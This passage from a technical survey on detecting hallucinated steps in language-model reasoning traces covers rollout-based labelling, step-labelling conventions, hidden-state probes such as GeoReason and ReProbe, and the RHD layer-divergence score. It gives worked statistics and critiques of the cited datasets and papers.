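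Noisy labels can still be useful for training. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%. Noisy labels are less suitable for testing whether a detector finds the right step, because a detector that judges a step correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

The other drawback of rollouts is the computation they require, which *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) lists alongside noise. With 16 rollouts per step, a trace of 32 steps needs 512 of them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* introduces OmegaPRM, which reduces the number by binary search, starting with a prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If the continuations fail, the first error must be in the first half, and if they succeed, it must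 be in the second. Repeating this on the half that contains the error locates one step among 32 in five tests, or 5 × 16 = 80 rollouts. OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them for further errors. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that this yields many labels from a few starting problems.

### ReTruthQA's rule and its assumptions

Sun's group adapted this search to reasoning models for its dataset ReTruthQA. A trace counts as hallucinated if, from some step onward, more than 90% of 16 rollouts fail. Fourteen failures are 87.5%, which is too few, so the rule requires 15 or 16. If the true failure rate from a step is f, the chance of meeting the rule is

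P = f¹⁶ + 16 f¹⁵(1 − f)

For f = 0.8 the two terms are 0.028 and 0.113, which add up to about 14%.

| True failure rate | Chance of 15 or 16 failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% |

The rule rarely accepts a step from which the model often succeeds. But it accepts a step whose true failure rate is exactly 90% about half the time, so repeating the search can shift the location by a few steps.

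Binary search also needs failure to persist once it begins. If rollouts fail after step 10, they must go on failing after steps 11, 12 and so on, because otherwise one test in the middle can't rule out half the trace. Self-correction breaks this assumption. Consider a trace of 32 steps that goes wrong at step 6, recovers at step 14 and goes wrong for good at step 27. The search proceeds as follows:

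1. After step 16, rollouts succeed, so the search moves to steps 17 to 32.
2. After step 24, they succeed, which leaves steps 25 to 32.
3. After step 28, they fail, which leaves steps 25 to 28.
4. After step 26, they succeed, which leaves steps 27 and 28.
5. After step 27, they fail, so the search returns step 27.

Step 27 caused the wrong answer, but the search missed the earlier error at step 6. The search can also make the opposite mistake and return an error that the model later repaired. If the early error had lasted from step 14 to step 20, the test after step 16 would have failed, and the search would have returned step 14.

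How often the success rate recovers after a fall depends on the threshold. When a model samples a trace, its true success rate after each step equals the average of the rates after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to write that step. The rate can therefore move either way, but it has no tendency to rise. By a standard result about such processes, if the success rate has fallen to 5%, the chance that it ever climbs back to 80% is at most 5/80, or about 6%. This limit holds if the same model, with the same sampling settings, writes both the trace and the rollouts. If the success rate has only fallen to 50%, the limit is 50/80, or about 63%, so binary search is much less safe with a threshold of 50% than with one of 5%. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* also offers some evidence that hallucinations persist, reporting that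 flawed chains resisted correction even when the researchers intervened where the hallucination began.

ReTruthQA's strict threshold therefore protects the search fairly well, but it excludes errors that the model usually repairs. A step-level detector may still need to find these errors.

The 90% rule is also weak at the end of the trace, because most continuations will repeat a conclusion the model has already written. Nearly every trace with a wrong answer should therefore meet the rule at one of its last steps, if not before. Sun and colleagues don't give a limit on how late the failing step may come, so using the rule to label whole traces may add little to a check of the final answer. The location of the failing step is more informative, but the published evaluation doesn't use it.

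Multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because a model can guess the right answer. Sun's group drew its science questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. It ran extra rollouts for traces with correct answers and labelled them truthful only if the success rate was above 90%. Guessing also makes hallucinated traces harder to identify. If a bad step left the model choosing evenly among four options, a quarter of the rollouts would succeed by luck, and the trace would meet the rule for hallucination at that step only 6% of the time. The rule therefore mostly catches errors that push the model towards one particular wrong option.

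### How ReTruthQA filters its traces

Sun's group generated the traces with two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and sampled 20 responses to each question. The mathematics problems came from MATH500 and two competitions. The multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, were a random sample of 1,000 from four existing datasets.

After the rollouts, the group used GPT-4o-Mini to filter the wrong traces. Given the question and the reasoning, but not the reference answer, GPT-4o-Mini scored the soundness of each trace from 0 to 1. The wrong traces that remain are therefore ones whose errors it missed or rated as minor. In comparisons on ReTruthQA, this puts critic models that evaluate text much as GPT-4o-Mini does at a disadvantage, because the filter removed many of the errors they would have caught. Detectors that use hidden states or attention are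 not affected by this selection.

Two annotators then judged each borderline trace independently, with a limit of 3 minutes for a multi-hop question, 5 for mathematics and 8 for science. If an annotator found no error within the limit, the trace counted as judged correct.

Sun and colleagues say they based the time limits on a reading speed of 200 to 300 words a minute and traces of 2,000 to 3,000 words, but reading a trace once at those rates takes between 7 and 15 minutes. Even a fast reader gets through only 900 words in 3 minutes and 1,500 in 5. Unless the multi-hop and mathematics traces are much shorter than the stated range, annotators often ran out of time before the end. Some of the errors that the filter counts as missed may therefore be ones that annotators never reached. The appendix on annotation gives no agreement rate for the two annotators.

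The final dataset is small:

| Domain | Questions | Traces | Truthful traces per question | Hallucinated traces per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 | 417 | 3.35 | 3.96 |
| Science | 88 | 541 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Multi-hop | 184 | 1,186 | 2.74 | 3.70 |

Between 50% and 57% of the traces are hallucinated, depending on the domain. These shares result from how the traces were selected, so they don't estimate how often the models hallucinate.

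The published version, retitled *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026), evaluates detectors using labels for whole traces. In one test, a detector must tell hallucinated traces from truthful ones, with one of each per question. In the other, it must rank the truthful traces for a question above the hallucinated ones. Neither test checks whether the detector identifies the right step, so a high score on ReTruthQA doesn't show that it can locate errors.

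The dataset's small size also limits comparisons between detectors. If the traces were independent, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 57 hallucinated and 57 truthful mathematics traces would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. A gap of a few points between two detectors in mathematics could easily be due to chance.

### Labels from a language model

Lu's group had Claude 4.5 read the traces and label every step directly, giving each sentence both a step label and a prefix label. The questions come from existing datasets, and the traces come from the three models whose base rates the first section compares.

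| Model | Questions | Traces kept | Steps | Steps per trace | Hallucinated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3,400 | about 2,500 | 58,619 | 23.3 | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3,000 | about 2,900 | 53,728 | 18.2 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,500 | about 2,800 | 89,918 | 32.0 | 13.7% |

The dataset has more than 200,000 labelled steps, which is enough to train probes, and it includes labels for what happens after an error. Its weakness is that the labels depend on the final answer.

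In the first of two labelling stages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference answer, ignoring differences in format such as "5.0" versus "five". The group then included this verdict in the prompt for labelling the steps. When the answer was wrong, the annotating model had to find the turning point that caused the failure and make sure the last prefix label showed an error. When the answer was right, it had to check whether the trace had corrected any earlier mistakes.

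Knowing the outcome should help an annotator find subtle errors, much as reference solutions helped the mathematicians who labelled ProcessBench. But the instruction here requires Claude to find a fault whenever the final answer differs from the reference, even if the reasoning is sound and the reference is wrong, as in the golfer puzzle described earlier. Claude also has to pick a turning point when a wrong answer comes from a vague question. A detector trained on such labels may partly learn to predict whether the final answer will match the reference, which can be useful but is a different task from recognising false statements.

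Lu's group then applied the consistency rules described earlier, which discard a trace if its last prefix label contradicts the verdict on the answer. They also discard a trace if the prefix label changes to correct at a hallucinated step after a long run of hallucinated prefixes, or to hallucinated at a correct step after a long run of correct prefixes. Contradictions after shorter runs can remain in the data, but anyone reusing the dataset can search for them with a few lines of code because every step has both a step label and a prefix label.

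For the last check, experts reviewed a random 5% of the traces that had passed the consistency rules. They looked for wrong step labels, especially in calculations and complex inferences, and checked that recoveries contained a real correction. The experts agreed with Claude more than 96% of the time, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the labels are as reliable as human ones.

That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. Most steps are correct, so an annotator who marked every step correct would already match 86% of Claude's labels on the DeepSeek traces. If the 96% applies to individual steps there, 1,000 steps would contain about 40 disagreements and 137 steps that Claude marked as hallucinated. If all 40 disagreements were among those 137 steps, 29% of the hallucination labels would be wrong. The actual error rate is probably lower, but the overall agreement rate alone can't rule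 out 29%. It would help to know the agreement rate for hallucinated steps alone, and whether the experts saw Claude's labels before judging.

*PRO-Step* shows how much agreement can vary by type of step. QwQ-32B labelled the steps of models that search for documents and then answer. In a human audit of 50 traces, agreement with its labels was 84%. A second audit, by a frontier model, used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps. The labellers had to decide whether a reasoning step added "new useful information", which is more subjective than whether it is true. Reasoning steps also made up just 10% of the audit. But a hallucination detector mainly has to judge reasoning steps, and an average over all types would have hidden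 the low agreement on them.

### Steps after the first error

Annotators need a rule for labelling the steps that follow an error. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that finds x = 2 when the correct value is 3. Later steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value, and it is debatable whether those steps are right or wrong. ProcessBench leaves them unlabelled. A detector that runs over a whole trace needs a rule for labelling them, and three such rules are common.

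The steps after an error can be labelled in three ways. The first is to label them all wrong, as ReTruthQA's search does by treating failure as permanent from the step it finds. The second is to judge each step on its own. DeltaBench does this for sections, and Lu's step labels do it for sentences. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) do it too, and under them a good step may correct an earlier mistake. The third is to judge the whole prefix, meaning the trace up to and including the step. Lu's prefix labels do this, so a later step counts as hallucinated until the model repairs the error.

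Here is an invented trace. A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for the original price.

1. The coat costs £80 after a discount of 20%.
2. Adding 20% back gives an original price of 80 × 1.2, or £96.
3. So the discount was 96 − 80, or £16.
4. With a 20% discount, the buyer pays 80% of the original price.
5. Wait, 80% of £96 is £76.80, so £96 is wrong.
6. The original price was 80 / 0.8, or £100.

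| Step | All wrong after the first error | Judged singly | Judged as a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base rate | 83% | 33% | 50% |

Two of these labels depend on rules that annotators should settle in advance. Step 3 states a false discount but subtracts correctly from step 2, so an annotator who checks only whether it follows from step 2 would label it truthful, and the base rate for steps judged individually would fall to 17%. Step 5 rejects £96 without giving the right price. It is marked as a repair in the table, but under a stricter rule the repair would not come until step 6, which would raise the prefix rate to 67%.

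A rollout test might find no error in this trace. The final answer is right, and if most continuations from step 2 also correct the mistake, no prefix will have a failure rate near 90%. ProcessBench would record the error in step 2 as index 1, because it numbers steps from 0, and it would have no label for the later correction.

The choice of convention affects what a detector learns. If every step after an error is labelled hallucinated, late steps get that label more often than early ones, and a detector can score well by tracking its position in the trace. The detector would also have to flag step 6, which is true and gives the right answer. This convention makes sense only if one error is enough to reject the trace, as may be the case for a proof that has to be correct throughout.

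Single judgements suit a tool that highlights false statements for a reader. They work less well for deciding whether to stop a model, because the label drops to 0 at step 4 even though the model has not corrected its claim that the coat cost £96. Prefix labels handle that case better, but the annotator must decide when a repair is complete.

The safest approach is to store the step label and the prefix label separately, along with the position of each error and its repair. A script can then derive the first error, or mark everything after it as wrong. If a dataset records only the first error, a script can't determine which later steps were true or whether the model recovered.

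## Detectors trained on hidden states

Once the steps are labeled, a builder can train a probe on the frozen model's hidden states. Probes are good at telling true answers from false ones when the answers are short and resemble the training data. They are much worse at finding the first wrong step in a trace, and a probe trained on one model usually fails on another.

### From a trace to a score

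The basic procedure has five stages:

1. Run the question and the trace through the model and save the hidden state of every token. A finished trace needs only one pass.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Combine the token vectors within each step into one vector.
4. Train a classifier to predict each step's label from its vector.
5. Set the threshold for flagging a step, using traces that played no part in training.

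No single layer suits every model. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short answers and found the best layer between the 12th and the 18th. Using the middle layer instead of the best one lowered AUROC by about 0.01, and using the last layer lowered it by about 0.03. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found the best layers closer to the end, typically layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 57 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Lu and colleagues, whose probes score sentences and prefixes, also report that the best layer may vary with the architecture. The safe method is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data. For each layer, this method trains a probe on four fifths of that data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats the process until each fifth has been held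 out. It then keeps the layer with the best average score.

Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens in a step, and last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. That vector can carry information about the whole step, because the model computes it from all the earlier tokens. With a linear probe, the score of the averaged vector equals the average of the token scores, so a short error in a long step may barely change the score. Suppose a step has 20 tokens, and an error near the end raises the scores of the last two tokens from −2 to 4. The mean is then −1.4, which corresponds to an error probability of 0.20, while the last token alone gives 0.98. But last-token pooling makes the score depend on a single token, often a full stop or a line break. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried both methods on reasoning steps in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational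 Graph* and found the mean slightly better.

The usual first classifier is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a step is wrong as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the step's vector and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the weights w and the offset b. A hidden state often has about 4,000 numbers, so with a few thousand examples the weights can easily fit noise. L2 regularisation reduces this risk by adding a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this recipe to whole traces. It trains on only 100 mathematics problems, takes the last token of each trace and predicts whether the final answer is wrong. At the level of steps, errors are rarer, and Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, compensate by weighting the two classes differently in training.

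The default threshold of 0.5 is rarely the right one. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests whether source documents support an answer, reports an F1 of 0.763 at that threshold, but the F1 drops to about 0.40 on two models that hallucinate about 10% of the time. Part of the drop comes from the lower hallucination rate, but developers should still set the threshold on held-out traces with a hallucination rate similar to that of the traces the detector will score.

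### Splitting the data by question

All traces for the same question must go into the same set, whether training, validation or test. Hidden states encode the topic of a text as well as any sign of error. If a model fails a question in 18 of 20 attempts and those attempts are divided between the training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise the question and predict failure. Dividing the steps of a single trace between sets is worse, since neighbouring steps often repeat the same wrong number. The layer and threshold should also be chosen without using the test questions.

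The leakage from having the same question in both training and test data is not always large. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) compared folds grouped by question with ungrouped folds and found differences of at most 2 percentage points. However, its probes predicted how a model reacts to an altered reasoning step, and a label that depends more on the question would leak more.

### Truth probes and the mean shift

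The first probes of this kind judged single statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to detect false statements, and Marks and Tegmark reported that models represent truth linearly, with a direction in hidden-state space that separates true statements from false ones. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) also cites work in which linear probes classified statements without truth labels. Later detectors added components such as networks that track how the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

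Lee, Seo and Lim tested whether the added machinery helps. They gave three models questions or dialogues with a ready-made response, either factual or hallucinated, and read the hidden state at the last token. If μ₀ is the average state for factual responses and μ₁ the average for hallucinated ones, the mean shift is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The simplest detector scores a response by how far its hidden state lies along δ. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models and three datasets.

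| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 regularisation | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| L2 logistic regression, average of five layers | 0.954 |

The mean shift alone provides most of the signal, but other dimensions can help remove noise. For example, one number in the hidden state might be the error signal plus noise, and another might be the same noise alone. The second number has the same average in both classes, so δ gives it no weight, yet subtracting it from the first removes the noise. Linear discriminant analysis makes this kind of correction, using shrinkage to stabilise its estimates of how the dimensions vary together. This method closes about 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the best single-layer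 probe.

None of the more complex designs that the group built for comparison beat regularised logistic regression. Those given an ordinary in-domain test scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The strength of the regularisation penalty mattered more than the architecture. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger penalty raised logistic regression's score from 0.935 to 0.957.

Lee, Seo and Lim also removed δ from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. The same drop would occur for any signal that logistic regression could use, because removing δ gives both classes the same average, and the best logistic regression for two classes with the same average has all its weights at zero. The tie with the neural network is therefore better evidence that the signal is simple.

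The paired-example setting differs from step detection in long traces because each item has one short response with one label, and the model did not write the response. When the group applied the mean shift from paired examples to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written, the AUROC was 0.477. The group also describes balancing the folds by label but doesn't mention keeping answers to the same question in the same fold. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, so leakage may have raised the scores. The paired-example result is a good reason to use regularised logistic regression as the baseline for a step detector, but it doesn't show that the baseline will find wrong steps.

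### Probes for reasoning steps

Simple probes have done much worse on real steps. Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. Logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on the average hidden state of each step, had AUROCs between 0.529 and 0.560. Only 0.2% of steps in the Boolean data had errors, which may partly explain the weak results there.

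Their own method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), examines the computation that produced a step:

1. Replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute network that does approximately the same computation with a small number of active features.
2. Trace which features influenced the model's output, and draw them as a graph.
3. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect.
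4. Train a classifier on those numbers.

CRV reached an AUROC of 0.925 on arithmetic, 0.759 on Boolean expressions and 0.702 on GSM8K. It is still far from practical on GSM8K, where catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean flagging about 80% of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs too much computation to serve as an everyday verifier. They excluded reasoning models because backtracking would obscure the basic computations they wanted to study.

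Ni and colleagues built a more practical detector called ReProbe, a transformer with under 10 million parameters. It takes features of each token, mixes information between tokens, averages the results over a step and estimates whether the step is correct. The features are either hidden states from all layers or a combination of attention weights and token scores. The group generated about 32,000 solutions to PRM800K problems and had the steps labelled by DeepSeek-R1 in one version and by the probed model itself in another.

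The measure here is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector's PR-AUC roughly equals the base rate, so scores from different datasets are not comparable. With Qwen3-8B's thinking mode off, the self-labelled probe on hidden states averaged 0.498 on mathematics, slightly behind the best process reward model at 0.514. On planning and factual questions, which its training data did not include, the probe led 0.667 to 0.595.

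The results are more mixed with thinking mode on, where each sentence counts as a step. In mathematics, the probe scored 0.403 for Qwen3-1.7B, against 0.371 for the best process reward model. For Qwen3-32B it scored 0.631 against 0.748, although it kept a small lead outside mathematics. The mathematics result for the larger model is hard to reconcile with Ni and colleagues' description of the probe as competitive or stronger in this mode.

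Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on reasoning models in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They trained a probe to predict whether a trace from Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B in thinking mode would end in the right answer, and split the data by problem. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used eleven text features, including sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore improved prediction only slightly over the text features.

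The same group used rollouts to find the step after which a failed trace could no longer reach the right answer. No single probe they tested located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the trace. The correctness probe also assigned at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the 8B model's traces that had such a step.

### GeoReason

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) introduces GeoReason, which treats the step vectors of a trace as a path and tries to detect the first error as a jump away from the region where correct steps lie. A teacher uses the true step labels to measure these jumps, and a student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from hidden states alone. For training and scoring, every step after the first error counts as wrong.

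The teacher works as follows:

1. Average the last layer's token vectors within each step.
2. Average the vectors of the correct steps in the trace, subtract that average from every step, and divide by the spread of the correct steps.
3. Project the result onto 16 directions chosen by contrastive PCA.
4. Compute seven features from the projected path.
5. Feed the features to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the step is wrong.

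Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Contrastive PCA looks for directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps. With the settings in the experiments, it takes the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

Here μ₀ and C₀ are the mean and covariance of correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ are those of first errors and later steps, with later steps counting a quarter as much. Along any direction, M gives the squared mean shift plus the variance of the errors minus the variance of the correct steps. A direction with a mean shift of 1 and a variance of 9 in both groups scores 1. A direction with a mean shift of 2 and a variance of 2 for errors and 1 for correct steps scores 5. Contrastive PCA therefore ranks the second direction higher, although the data vary much more along the first.

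The seven features are:

- the projected position of the step
- its distance from the centre
- that distance relative to the correct steps in the trace
- the length of the latest move
- the change from the previous move
- a running average of the squares of those two quantities over three steps
- the cosine of the angle between the last two moves, which is low when the path turns sharply

The student is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence of step vectors forwards and backwards. It is trained on the true labels and the teacher's probabilities and features. Once trained, it works without labels, but it can't be used to stop a model midway through its reasoning because it requires the finished trace.

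### What the localisation theorem assumes

Alvarez and Baheri prove that a threshold on a transport score, which measures how far a move lies from the usual moves between correct steps, finds the first error with high probability. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Before the first error, scores rarely rise far above a typical value μ, and the chance of a large rise falls off exponentially.
- The first error scores at least μ + γ, except with probability β.
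- The estimated scores up to that point are all within γ/4 of the true ones, except with probability α.

If the threshold is μ + γ/2 and the first error is at step τ, the chance of finding exactly that step is at least

1 − α − β − (τ − 1)q

where q is the theorem's limit on the chance that a correct step scores more than γ/4 above μ. Take α = β = 0.05 and q = 0.01. The guarantee is 85% for an error at step 6 and 50% at step 41, and it vanishes by step 91. It is therefore weak for long traces unless q is very small.

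The theorem relies mostly on the second assumption, that a first error produces a jump larger than the normal variation between correct steps. Anyone building a detector would want to establish that this holds. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that a method based on geometry alone can't guarantee finding an error whose hidden states look like those of correct reasoning. The theorem doesn't cover the student directly, but a separate result shows that the student makes the same decisions as the teacher if, on every step, their scores differ by less than the teacher's smallest distance from the threshold.

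### How the student can rank well and locate badly

Each cell gives the AUROC for steps, followed by the accuracy in finding the first error.

| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses test labels) | 0.910 / 68.7% | 0.985 / 88.4% | 0.940 / 68.7% | 0.960 / 93.2% |
| Student | 0.750 / 34.4% | 0.998 / 92.9% | 0.884 / 78.6% | 0.965 / 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 / 24.4% | 0.913 / 68.8% | 0.786 / 68.7% | 0.900 / 89.3% |
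| Token entropy | 0.571 / 46.3% | 0.545 / 43.8% | 0.508 / 42.3% | 0.644 / 68.5% |
| Token perplexity | 0.512 / 43.2% | 0.458 / 39.0% | 0.484 / 46.4% | 0.671 / 78.2% |
| LLM-Check (attention) | 0.619 / 43.8% | 0.480 / 49.2% | 0.557 / 49.8% | 0.698 / 50.0% |

Alvarez and Baheri write that both their models beat the baselines in-domain. On ProcessBench, the student's AUROC is well above that of token entropy, perplexity and LLM-Check, but its first-error accuracy of 34.4% is below theirs.

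The two results are compatible because AUROC compares pairs of steps, while first-error accuracy requires the first flag in a trace to fall on the right step. A detector that outputs only "flag" or "no flag", and flags 60% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones, has an AUROC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2, or 0.75. If the first error is at step 6 and the flags are independent, the probability that the detector flags none of the first five steps and then flags the sixth is 0.9⁵ × 0.6, or about 35%.

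Flagging an error late also lowers AUROC only slightly. If a ten-step trace goes wrong at step 5, a detector that flags only steps 7 to 10 catches four of the six steps that count as wrong. Its AUROC within the trace is therefore 0.83, but its first-error accuracy is zero.

Traces without errors can also raise token entropy's score. LLM-Check's accuracy of almost exactly 50% on HaluEval and TruthfulQA suggests that error-free items count toward accuracy, and that a method gets them right by flagging nothing. If so, a poor detector can score well with a threshold so high that it rarely flags anything. Token entropy's score doesn't show that it locates errors well. A fair report would separate traces with and without errors, as ProcessBench's F1 does, and include the score of a detector that never flags anything.

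The student's near-perfect results on PRM800K need a similar check. Many solutions in that dataset stop at the first wrong step, and a network that reads backwards can identify the last step. It could score well by flagging the last step of any solution that stops without an answer.

HaluEval and TruthfulQA are poor tests of detection in long traces because most of their items are short responses to a question or dialogue. In a one-sentence response, finding the first error is the same task as deciding whether the response is wrong. The linear probe reaches 89.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA but 24.4% on ProcessBench, which shows how different the tasks are.

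### Why the teacher is not an upper bound

Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that the teacher is not deployable, because it requires the labels of the trace it is scoring. They treat it as a diagnostic upper bound on the signal in the hidden states, but the way it uses the labels makes even that interpretation doubtful.

The teacher measures every step relative to the average of the correct steps. Only correct steps contribute to that average, and each one pulls it towards itself. If a trace has only one correct step, that step is the average, so its normalised vector is exactly zero whatever the hidden states contain.

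The effect shrinks in longer traces but can remain large. Suppose correct and wrong steps come from the same normal distribution, so the hidden states carry no information about errors, and a trace has five correct steps. In each direction, the expected squared distance from the average of the correct steps is 0.8 times the variance for a correct step and 1.2 times for a wrong one. Ranking the steps by their total squared distance over 16 independent directions would give an AUROC of about 0.79. The real teacher may also pick up a genuine signal, but we can't tell how much from its scores.

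The teacher is also not an upper bound, because the student beats it in several tests. The student has higher AUROC and first-error accuracy on PRM800K. It also has higher AUROC on ProcessBench (0.625 to 0.592) when neither model was trained on that dataset.

### Moving a probe to another model or dataset

The student's AUROC collapses on the hidden states of a model it did not train on.

| Trained on | Tested on Qwen | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral |
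|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.936 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Llama | 0.515 | 0.935 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.488 | 0.585 | 0.939 |

First-error accuracy falls from about 75% to between 27.0% and 35.4%, and three of the six cross-model AUROCs are well below chance. This is probably because each model develops its own coordinates during training, so a direction linked to errors in Qwen can represent something unrelated in Mistral. The teacher's AUROC stays between 0.901 and 0.917 across all nine pairs, but the teacher uses the test labels each time, and the leak described above works the same way in any model.

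*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with whole answers. A classifier trained on one model's raw hidden states had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on another's. Features built from the distances between pairs of tokens transferred better, at 0.62 to 0.67. That is about level with perplexity, which needs no training. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and compares their meanings, did better, at about 0.75.

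Changing the dataset also hurts. Alvarez and Baheri trained GeoReason on three datasets and tested it on the fourth:

| Held-out dataset | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Teacher first-error accuracy | Student first-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 | 0.625 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.690 | 0.513 | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.583 | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 | 0.514 | 89.0% | 50.4% |

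Even the teacher does poorly on the two mathematical datasets, which qualifies the paper's claim that the teacher transfers stably. The student locates the first error on ProcessBench more often without training on that dataset (38.7%) than with it (34.4%), although its AUROC is lower without the training. First-error accuracy therefore does not reliably measure how much the student learned from that data.

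Other probes also perform worse on datasets they were not trained on. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, getting AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. CRV's AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.702 to 0.570 when it was trained on arithmetic expressions, but training on all three tasks together restored it to 0.706. Lee, Seo and Lim found that the mean-shift directions of different datasets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA.

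ReProbe's lead on planning and factual questions is the main exception, and its training data may help explain that lead. Ni and colleagues compared two sets of 2,000 training questions and found that the more varied set raised the average PR-AUC outside mathematics from 0.525 to 0.578. Someone building a detector with a fixed labelling budget should therefore label many kinds of question, and keep at least one whole dataset for testing.

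A probe must be trained separately for each model that supplies hidden states, but one probe can check text from several models if the same open model reads all of it. Mrykhin and Malykh tested this with answers to TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Most detectors did best on answers from their own model, but the detector using the largest reader, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best on other models' answers too. *Grounding Probes* also uses a fixed reader and ties each probe to one reader, layer and numerical precision, so a probe must be checked again even if only the precision changes. Both studies evaluate finished answers, so they do not show how well a fixed reader would find a wrong step in another model's reasoning.

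## Detectors that compute a score from layers and attention

Sun and colleagues developed Reasoning Hallucination Detection (RHD), which computes a few quantities from the model's late layers and its attention. It uses labels mainly to set four weights, whereas a probe learns thousands of weights from labelled steps. RHD scores each step but produces one verdict for the whole trace. On their own dataset, ReTruthQA, it outperforms most of the alternatives they tried, although its lead in mathematics is about the size of the measurement error.

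### The reasoning score

RHD relies on the hypothesis that a model's early layers mostly pass information along while its late layers do the harder reasoning. If that is right, a prediction that changes a lot in the late layers took more reasoning than one that had already settled. The reasoning score measures the change as follows:

1. Take a token's hidden state at one of the chosen late layers.
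2. Pass it through the model's output layer, as if no later layers existed. This technique, the logit lens, gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. Compute the same distribution from the final layer.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. Average the result over the chosen layers and over all the tokens in the step.

For step k, with tokens cₖ and chosen layers J, the formula is

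Rₖ = (1/|cₖ|) Σₜ (1/|J|) Σⱼ JSD(q_N(t), qⱼ(t))

where q_N(t) is the final layer's distribution at token t and qⱼ(t) is the distribution at layer j. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

Suppose a late layer gives the digits 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each, and the final layer gives 90% to 3 and 10% to 4. The divergence is 0.15 with logarithms to base 2. If the late layer had given the same probabilities as the final layer, the divergence would be zero.

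Sun and colleagues take a high score as a sign of deep reasoning and a low score as one of shallow pattern-matching, but they treat scores above 4 as possible overthinking.

The reported scores must include a scaling factor that the formula leaves out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 in base 2, so an average of raw divergences can't reach 4. Anyone who reimplements RHD should look for the factor in the released code, because without it the threshold for overthinking would never take effect.

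When a model copies a number from the question or finishes a stock phrase, its prediction may settle early because the next token is obvious, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning.

### A test with irrelevant sentences

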